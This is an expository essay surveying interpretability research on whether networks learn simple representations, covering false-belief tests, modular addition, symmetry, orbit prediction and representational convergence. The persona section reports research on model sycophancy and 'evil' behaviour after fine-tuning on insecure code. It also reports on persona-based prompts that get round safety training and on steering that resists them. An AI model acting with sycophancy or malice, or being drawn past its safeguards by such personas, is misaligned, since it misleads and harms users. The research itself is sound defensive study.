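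Steele and colleagues also tried another level of the regress by asking what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In early tests on single models, they found that these questions involved the same stored colours but separate directions for selecting them. If other models work the same way, each further level may need additional mechanisms, and a model could learn only the few levels that people write about.

### When the story changes

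A model can pass a false-belief test by recognising a familiar kind of story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early dispute about this. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 newly written tasks and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones.

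GPT-3.5 is old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes frontier models as brittle to simple changes in a test's format. The book adds that models which correctly say what someone believes don't always act accordingly. However, shortcuts can't explain every success. Steele and colleagues shuffled the order of events and always mentioned two colours, so a model couldn't pass by repeating the last colour or the only one mentioned. Three models with 3 billion parameters did not pass reliably, but three with 7 billion did.

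When models fail on longer stories, they may be failing to reason about beliefs or just losing track of events. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had a language model translate each story into a formal list of events. An ordinary program then worked out where everything was and what each character had seen or heard, and the language model answered from that record. On questions about people's beliefs and goals as they moved around a home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69% without the record and 91% with it, while human participants scored 82.5%. On questions about conversations that some characters had partly missed, it scored 41% without the record and 79% with it, while human participants scored 87.5%.

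So most of the difficulty was in keeping track of events. Yi and colleagues' program needed only seven kinds of action, such as opening, grabbing and telling, to cover three benchmarks. A short description is enough for these tests partly because they are set in very simple worlds. The researchers also inspected 40 of the mistakes that GPT-4o still made with the record, and found that in 27 of them the record was correct but the model reasoned badly. In one, Karen saw some chips in the microwave and left them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

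### Directions for character

People also predict each other from character, expecting a flatterer to agree and a bully to threaten. Language models need to do something similar because the next words of a text depend on who is speaking. Researchers call such a character a persona, and the term includes the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions for three traits, which they called persona vectors, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and a second model discards answers that don't fit the prompt or don't make sense. The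 persona vector is a difference between two averages:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite.

Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The vectors also help explain why models further trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Where is the Mind?* attributes this to a shift along the "evil" direction.

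Successful steering does not prove that a model represents evil as a single quantity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of prompting for a trait gave different vectors, all of which steered the model but brought out different sides of the trait. Vectors extracted very early in training could also steer the finished model, although their similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

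In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters in three open models. They asked each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted each role to get a vector for it. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among these vectors. The first dimension, which captured the most variation, ran from fantastical characters to ones like the assistant, and it ordered the roles very similarly in all three models. By the third dimension, one model's ordering had almost nothing in common with those of the other two. This only partly supports the idea that different networks will find the same distinct concepts, and the similarity may arise because all three models learned from human writing.

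Lu and colleagues calculated the assistant axis by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the model's average activations as its usual assistant. They then steered the models along this axis. Told that it was a debugger and asked its name, the model Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but when they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The researchers also set a minimum position on the axis and moved the activations back whenever they fell below it. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round the safety training, without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

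The axis leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. In a separate experiment, a model's position on it during one answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the next answer was harmful, so position accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. All the persona dimensions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations, though much of the rest probably concerns the topic and grammar of the answer. The small number of dimensions also partly reflects the method, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes whatever a character does differently from one situation to the next. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single direction can fully represent the assistant.

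### From beliefs to actions

Whether a pedestrian will step into the road depends on what they have seen, how cautious they generally are, where they want to go and how they weigh the risk. Prakash and colleagues explain how a model finds a belief that follows directly from a short story, and Lu and colleagues describe average tendencies. Neither explains how a model combines a character's beliefs and goals to predict an action, and Steele and colleagues say that their texts don't test this. The short descriptions found so far therefore cover simple stories and broad character traits, but not agents in general.

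This does not confirm Sutton's view, because researchers have barely examined the rest. It is also hard to study a skill that a model lacks. If a model misjudges what Karen wanted, a simple explanation of its answer would show how it went wrong, but not whether a good representation of Karen could be simple.

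## Do networks represent symmetries in a simple way?

Symmetries are Sutton's last example. Mathematicians have an exact theory of them, so researchers know what some simple solutions would look like before they examine a network that has learned a symmetry. The open questions are whether networks learn such solutions, and whether researchers can agree on which one a given network has learned.

### Adding on a clock

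Ignoring the numbers on its face, a clock with five hours looks the same after a turn of any whole number of hours. These turns, including a turn of zero, are the clock's rotational symmetries, and they form a group. Each change in a group can be undone by a change in the group, and any two made in a row have the same effect as a single change in the group. For example, a turn of three hours followed by a turn of four leaves the clock where a turn of two would. Mathematicians write this as 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Adding modulo p is therefore equivalent to combining the rotational symmetries of a clock with p hours.

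Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add modulo 113. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after memorising those it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others. The researchers concluded that it adds a and b in four steps:

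1. It turns each number into waves. For each of a few frequencies k, it encodes a as cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). These two values give the position of a clock hand that moves k hours for every unit of a.
2. It adds the angles. The network multiplies the waves for a and b and combines the products by a rule from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar rule for the sine. This gives the position of the hand for a + b.
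3. It compares that position with every possible answer c. A weighted sum produces cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the frequencies, so that each answer gets the score

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The sum is easy to check by hand for 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock. Only k = 1 and k = 2 are needed, since k = 3 and k = 4 repeat the same cosines.

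| Answer c | 3 + 4 − c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel everywhere else. A single slow wave would give the correct answer a much smaller lead over its neighbours, especially on a big clock. With 113 hours and only k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

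The score depends only on a + b − c, so adding the same amount to both a and c leaves it unchanged. The network has learned equivariance, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way, although nobody built this property in.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it with causal interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so what the formula leaves out was mostly noise that made the predictions worse. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer, 433 closely followed waves of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with values calculated from those waves raised the loss by only 3%. But the analysis took a lot of manual effort, even though the network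 had only one layer and the task had only one rule.

### Clocks and pizzas

The circle itself is a well-replicated finding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts instead that the possible answers will all end up equally far apart, which would take 112 dimensions for a 113-hour clock.

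The rest of the account became less certain in 2023, when Zhong and colleagues described a second method that some networks used instead. They called the method above the "clock" and the second one the "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods place a and b on a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two points.

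On the five-hour clock, neighbouring hours are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. A clock adds these angles to get 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. A pizza finds the midpoint between the two positions, which is in the direction 252°. For 2 + 0, which has the same answer, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, 72°. A pizza must therefore treat opposite directions as the same answer. Its signal is also weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. For 2 + 0, the midpoint is less than half as far from the centre as it is for 3 + 4.

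Training settings affected which method appeared, and a single network could contain both. The structure of the problem therefore did not by itself determine the solution. If networks can learn several ways to do addition on a clock, there are presumably many more ways to represent a street scene.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two methods are closely related. Each pair of numbers corresponds to a point on one circle and a point on another, and all these pairs of points together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The paper derives equations which show that the pizza's disc is a flattened image of this torus. It also argues that the networks tend to compute the same final scores, and that their middle layers differ because of how the first layer lines up its waves for a and b.

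McCracken and colleagues looked for a description that fits every variant, and based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers treated as equivalent because they leave the same remainder. The theorem guarantees that the lists share exactly one number, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and multiply to 91.

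Since 113 is prime, it has no such lists. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets. A neuron with frequency k responds to the numbers near the peaks of its wave, and its connections ensure that the correct answer is always among those numbers. Each additional frequency rules out more wrong answers.

McCracken and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough on a 113-hour clock for at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. A clock with a million hours needs only twelve. In networks with up to four layers, the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted, except in the simplest design, which has one hidden layer and no learned encoding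 of the inputs. That design uses every possible frequency, or 56 for a 113-hour clock.

Whether clocks and pizzas are therefore "one algorithm" depends partly on how much detail we ignore. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists differently. Someone editing a pizza's weights would still need to know about the midpoint. But the shared description has some content, because its prediction about the number of frequencies could have been wrong.

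### Rearranging five objects

Turns of a clock are unusually easy to combine because their order makes no difference. Rearrangements are harder, since swapping the first two of five objects and then moving the last one to the front gives a different result from making the same two moves in the opposite order. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, which form 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows earlier work in training a network to combine 40% of these pairs and testing it on the other 8,640. Each rearrangement in the test has appeared in training, but the pairs are new, so the network can succeed only by learning how rearrangements combine.

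*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used representation theory to extend the account of modular addition to this task. In that field, a "representation" assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found. On this account, a network that combines rearrangements uses larger matrices in the same way.

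*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different explanation of networks trained under the same conditions. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that have something in common. The 120 rearrangements fall into five sets of 24 according to where the last object ends up, and into two sets of 60 according to whether they require an even or odd number of swaps. Such facts can be easy to combine. For example, an even rearrangement followed by an odd one is always odd, which rules out half the answers. A network that tracks enough of these facts can find the answer without multiplying matrices.

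McCracken and colleagues say the second account refuted the claim that the first is universal. The two are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. The fact "the last object moves to third place" can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from one of the smaller matrices. A network that only tracks facts like this will therefore contain traces of the matrices, and finding those traces doesn't show that the network multiplies them. Researchers need to intervene on the steps where the two accounts differ. McCracken and colleagues regard the coset result as consistent with their own theory, but they tested that theory only on clocks and offer it as a conjecture for other groups.

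These disputes don't support Sutton much, because each side has a short description of the networks and they disagree about which one is correct. But the disputes do show that choosing between short descriptions can be hard, even for small networks whose task fits in a single table.

### Months, chords and stars

A network that trains on ordinary text has no table of a group to complete, but the text can still contain symmetries. Language models place the months on a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* offers an explanation based only on which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur close together. The explanation starts from the quantity

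Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. For two months, M depends mostly on the interval between them. January and February occur together about as often as November and December do.

If M depends only on the interval, then in a table of M for the twelve months each row is the row above shifted one place along. Multiplying this table by a wave with a whole number of cycles per year gives the same wave, rescaled. Simple methods for computing word embeddings keep the patterns that the table stretches most. The table stretches the slowest wave most because nearby months share more contexts than distant ones. The cosine and sine of this wave give month m the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which lie on a circle. The adding network uses the same waves, although computing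 word embeddings involves no arithmetic on months.

The same reasoning explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could extract a map from language models with linear probes. If how often two places occur together depends mainly on the distance between them, their embeddings contain slow waves across the map. The slowest wave rises steadily from one side to the other, so a weighted sum can estimate longitude roughly from that wave alone, and more precisely by adding faster waves.

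Another experiment removed all the information about how often months occur together. The circle survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, with the months in the right order, because thousands of other words also depend on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Information about the time of year is thus highly redundant in real text, as Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent.

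*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other groups. It proved that if the statistics of a family of words are symmetric under a group, the embeddings must consist of entries from that group's matrices. The researchers tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every note by the same interval turns one major chord into another, and turning the intervals upside down exchanges major and minor. If these changes made no difference to how often chords occur together, 19 numbers could replace the 300 distinct entries in the table of co-occurrences. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82% of the table's variation. The embeddings matched the predicted shape with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and contained the circle of fifths.

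Storan and colleagues' results for stars and other objects in the sky are more mixed. Other researchers had reported that language models place these objects on a sphere. When Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations, they found a more complicated shape in five of the seven models, built from the equivalents of waves on a sphere. Embeddings from just four astronomy books put the objects roughly where they belong in the sky, but with an average similarity of only 0.55. Describing the shape as a sphere was simple but missed part of the structure, which Storan and colleagues needed the theory to see.

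The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the match with large language models has been observed but not proved. Unlike word embeddings, a language model adjusts its representation of a word to the context. The theory doesn't explain why the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month. Months, chords and stars are also unusually regular. Most words don't belong to a family in which every member plays an equivalent role, and the theory doesn't cover them.

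### Should engineers build symmetry in?

Networks can evidently learn some symmetries without help, as Sutton would expect, but some physicists still want engineers to build them in. Kyle Cranmer, quoted by Nielsen, says that problems such as lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the symmetries are enforced. He suspects that learning them from data would take far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and gives molecular dynamics, protein folding and computer graphics as further examples. He thinks the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

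Lattice field theory is a strong case for using symmetries, because data are scarce and physicists know the symmetries exactly. Physicists use it to calculate the behaviour of particles and forces on a grid of points in space and time. *Equivariant flow-based sampling for lattice gauge theory* (2020) notes that for strong forces this is the only known way to get answers from first principles. Kanwar, in *Generative AI for LQCD*, says around a thousand samples exist at the finest resolutions, each with about ten billion components. Cranmer, Kanwar and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in machine-learning-based sampling motivated by lattice quantum chromodynamics*, a review that Rezende co-wrote, call generative models a promising tool for such sampling problems.

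The kind of symmetry may matter as much as the shortage of data. Three angles are enough to describe any rotation of a whole scene, so a training set can include a fair selection of rotated examples. A gauge symmetry allows a separate change at every point of the grid. With only two options per point, a grid of 100 points would have 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent versions, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any training set to cover. This would explain why Cranmer said "exponentially", though his remark was informal. *Equivariance and generalization in neural networks* (Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that building in even a simpler symmetry helps in this field, namely that the same laws hold at every place on the grid.

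The best evidence on rotations comes from *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024). They simulated three to ten solid objects falling and colliding, and trained two kinds of network to predict where the objects would be a moment later. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was an equivariant transformer of their own design, which guarantees that rotating, shifting or reflecting the scene does the same to the prediction. At every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's.

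That is a large advantage. Based on the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. But computation here is measured in idealised operations, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant software was less efficient.

The fitted curves also leave room for Sutton's view that scale wins in the end. They are

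loss of the ordinary network = 1.03 / C^0.268

loss of the equivariant network = 0.14 / C^0.236,

where C is the number of operations. Taken literally, the ordinary network improves slightly faster and would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations. The two exponents are too uncertain for this to count as a forecast, and the largest language models of 2024 already used about a million times more computation than the biggest run in the study. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about what happens beyond the range they tested.

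They also tried data augmentation, training on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of each scene. When the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes over a small dataset, augmentation made it as good as the equivariant one. This follows Sutton's advice about architecture, but people still supply the knowledge of which changes to make. Neither network was a pure test of his view, because both had built-in information about which surfaces belonged to the same object. Both also forced each object to stay rigid, which improved performance substantially in early trials.

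Protein folding, one of Rezende's examples, is now evidence for the opposing view. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, does not have an equivariant architecture. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers, like those of a 2023 system that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, found no benefit from equivariance and used augmentation instead. Augmenting the data with rotated molecules takes little compute and covers the symmetry well, so these results don't contradict the physicists' claim about gauge symmetry.

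All these comparisons measure errors, not how readable a network is. A researcher knows from an equivariant network's design how its activations change when the scene rotates. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies could have learned one compact rule, as the adding network did, or many special cases that together give nearly the same predictions. Brehmer and colleagues guess that a few of their equivariant network's geometric components can handle free movement and gravity, while detecting collisions precisely takes a much larger number of ordinary components. If they are right, the symmetry gives a short description of how objects fall but helps much less in describing what happens when they collide.

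## When the world has a simple structure, does training find it?

The networks that learned to add on a clock found a short rule that nobody had given them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains why this might happen more generally. Natural laws give the world structure, training data inherit that structure, and a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned or approximated it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They allow that a network may sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics instead.

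The motion of planets is a good test of this reasoning, because its law fits on one line.

### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses predict orbits very well, but Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

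In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems that were not in its training data.

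To find out what the network had learned besides prediction, they developed the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way instead of another. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the simplest test world to a row of lily pads. A frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and the network trains on the calls alone. The probe then works as follows:

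1. The researchers give every pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 examples, each pairing a series of calls with the label of the pad where the frog ended up.
3. They ask the network for the labels after many other series of calls.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.

A network that thinks in terms of pads should give the same answer whenever two series lead to the same pad, and should often give different answers when they don't. The probe therefore has two scores:

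respecting the state = P(same answer | same pad)

distinguishing the state = 1 − P(same answer | different pads).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, and an older kind of network scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, with boards in place of pads, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

The training task explains part of this. With five pads, the legal next calls depend only on whether the frog is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, so a network can make legal predictions without distinguishing the three middle pads. The networks tended to confuse states that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to draw the Othello board, it often misplaced discs but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

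The Othello scores are also hard to interpret. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, better overall than the one that had trained on 20 million games. Yet training on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it had to learn which colour had more discs. The trained network must have contained something useful about the board that the probe missed. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the board can be read from a network trained on Othello if its discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

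### Five laws of gravity

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues defined the state as the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are enough to determine the next position under Newton's mechanics. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of systems produced five formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a very simple predictor that received the true state, the search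 found Newton's law every time, so the data did not cause the failure.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. But the formulas are probably not laws that the network contains. The search always returns some short combination of sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so any set of bad predictions will produce a strange formula.

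Fine-tuning may also have damaged what it was supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but also trained a linear probe on the original network without changing its weights. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear predictor that used the raw positions and only 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance harder to read from the activations. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

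Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on simulated supernovas. All of them predicted the supernovas badly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, apparently because the network had learned about the energy during the test.

A readable force still falls short of Newton's law. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average, and Internò and colleagues did not intervene on the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. There is also a reason to expect the force in any network that predicts orbits well. For short time steps Δt,

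next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

An accurate prediction of a planet's next position implies its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A network could therefore encode the force without ever computing it from masses and distances. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because anyone who fine-tunes such a network on a narrow set of forces may get poor results, whatever the network encoded beforehand.

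### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers. The lists started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe on these lists accounted for only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't work out distances reliably, let alone forces. Internò and colleagues' result suggests that later layers partly correct the map.

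Liu and colleagues made three changes, using simplified data with one planet, a star of fixed mass and a single time step. First, they made space smooth by giving the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins. They preferred this to using fewer bins, which also helps because each bin then appears more often in the training data. In experiments with simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

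With this change, small errors built up when the network predicted a long stretch of orbit by feeding each prediction back in as input, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this buildup by forcing every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had chosen bins.

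The network still did not learn Newton's law. When it could use 100 past positions, linear probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the size and shape of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. The third change let the network see only the last two positions. The probes then accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the forces and about 90% for the ellipse. Two positions show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction, and the force determines how its path will bend.

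Both results support the step from a simple world to a simple representation, since an ellipse and a force law are both short descriptions. But the amount of history the network could see, not the world's structure, determined which one it learned. The ellipse suits the task better, because noise in any one position matters less when there are 100 of them, and the networks that saw more history made smaller errors. The ellipse is also close to a natural latent, since any stretch of an orbit reveals the whole ellipse, whereas the force changes from moment to moment.

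In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a world-model need not include Newtonian physics. People easily predict the flight of a ball, probably by extending a curve rather than solving equations. He and his colleagues still prefer the force law because they expect it to keep working in situations unlike any in training. They present this expectation as speculation and did not test it.

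The experiment partly supports Sutton. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and building in this knowledge made its predictions worse. Someone studying an unknown law would not know what limit to set, and could not find it by choosing the most accurate network. Probing also requires knowing in advance what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also used no causal interventions, so nobody knows which of these quantities each network used.

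### Does a language model add by rule?

Ordinary addition is another simple structure, and the text used to train language models contains many examples of it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues searched language models for the neurons that produce the answer to a sum such as 27 + 48, and found no general procedure. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer that lies in a certain range or has a certain last digit, and raised the scores of the answers that fit. The correct answer scored highest because it fitted many patterns at once. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics, and Vafa and colleagues cite it to support their own conclusions.

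Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a tidier conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that language models encode a number a on a helix, a curve that circles round while it moves steadily forward. Its coordinates are

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T),

with a separate circle for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, much as the clock method does for modular addition. For 27 + 48, the circle with period 10 turns 7 and 8 into 5, which is the last digit. The circle with period 100 gives 75, and the steady coordinate rules out 175 and 275.

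These findings are largely compatible, because one describes how the model encodes numbers and the other describes what single neurons do with them. A typical neuron responds only when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. If it reads the circle with period 10, it responds to numbers with a few neighbouring last digits, such as 4, 5 and 6. If it reads the steady coordinate, it responds to all numbers above a certain size. Someone who examined these neurons one at a time would see heuristics, even if all of them read the same helix. The neurons in McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition work similarly, each ruling out some wrong answers.

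The two studies still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one method. The pattern of mistakes could help settle this. A loose collection of heuristics should fail on sums that few of its patterns cover, while a single method should do about equally well on all sums of similar size. But a model that read its circles imprecisely would also make mistakes, often giving a nearby number, so the evidence might remain ambiguous. Either way, the helix is a short description of the numbers, but the neurons' use of it takes much longer to describe.

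### Two networks that draw the same skull

Good performance may be very weak evidence that a representation is simple. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made slightly altered versions for the next visitors to choose from. One line of pictures led to a skull. The researchers then trained another network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull.

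The two networks produced matching images but represented them differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight could open or close the skull's mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call representations like the trained network's fractured, because they split a single idea such as left-right symmetry into separate pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with each other. They suspect large models have the same problem and that it could limit how well these models generalise and keep learning.

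The comparison shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar representations, but it is weaker evidence about large models. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, so it never had to handle a new case in which a unified representation of a mouth would have helped. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reasoning applies only to networks that generalise, and memorising a picture doesn't require generalising. The Picbreeder network, by contrast, developed as visitors repeatedly chose among its variants, which may have favoured networks in which small changes produced sensible new pictures. The difference in representations could therefore come from the changing goals and the human choices as much as from the training algorithm. The comparison also covered only a few small networks, and the best-known examples are striking partly because people can name what the weights do.

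*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) offers a more demanding comparison, training transformers and recurrent networks to predict random walks on a grid. Each walk had to reach a fixed endpoint after a set number of steps. In the simplest case, the best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the endpoint and the number of steps left. The transformers extracted a summary of this kind in their first attention block, and later layers turned it into a prediction. The summary was the same across several versions of the task. The recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, also reached the best possible score but did not isolate the summary in a separate stage. Architecture thus affected how easily researchers could find the world's structure, even in a task that required generalisation.

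### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the world's structure strongly determines the representations networks learn, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts that networks' representations will become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some train on pictures and others on text. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to the shadows that prisoners see in Plato's allegory of the cave, and propose that capable networks recover a statistical model of the reality behind both.

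Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the k others whose activations in the vision network were most similar, and did the same for the captions in the language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

alignment = average over items i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

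where A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i.

Better language models had higher scores, but the highest were only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched on average. This is still far above chance, because two random lists of ten from a thousand items would share only about 0.1 items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so nobody should expect a score close to 1.

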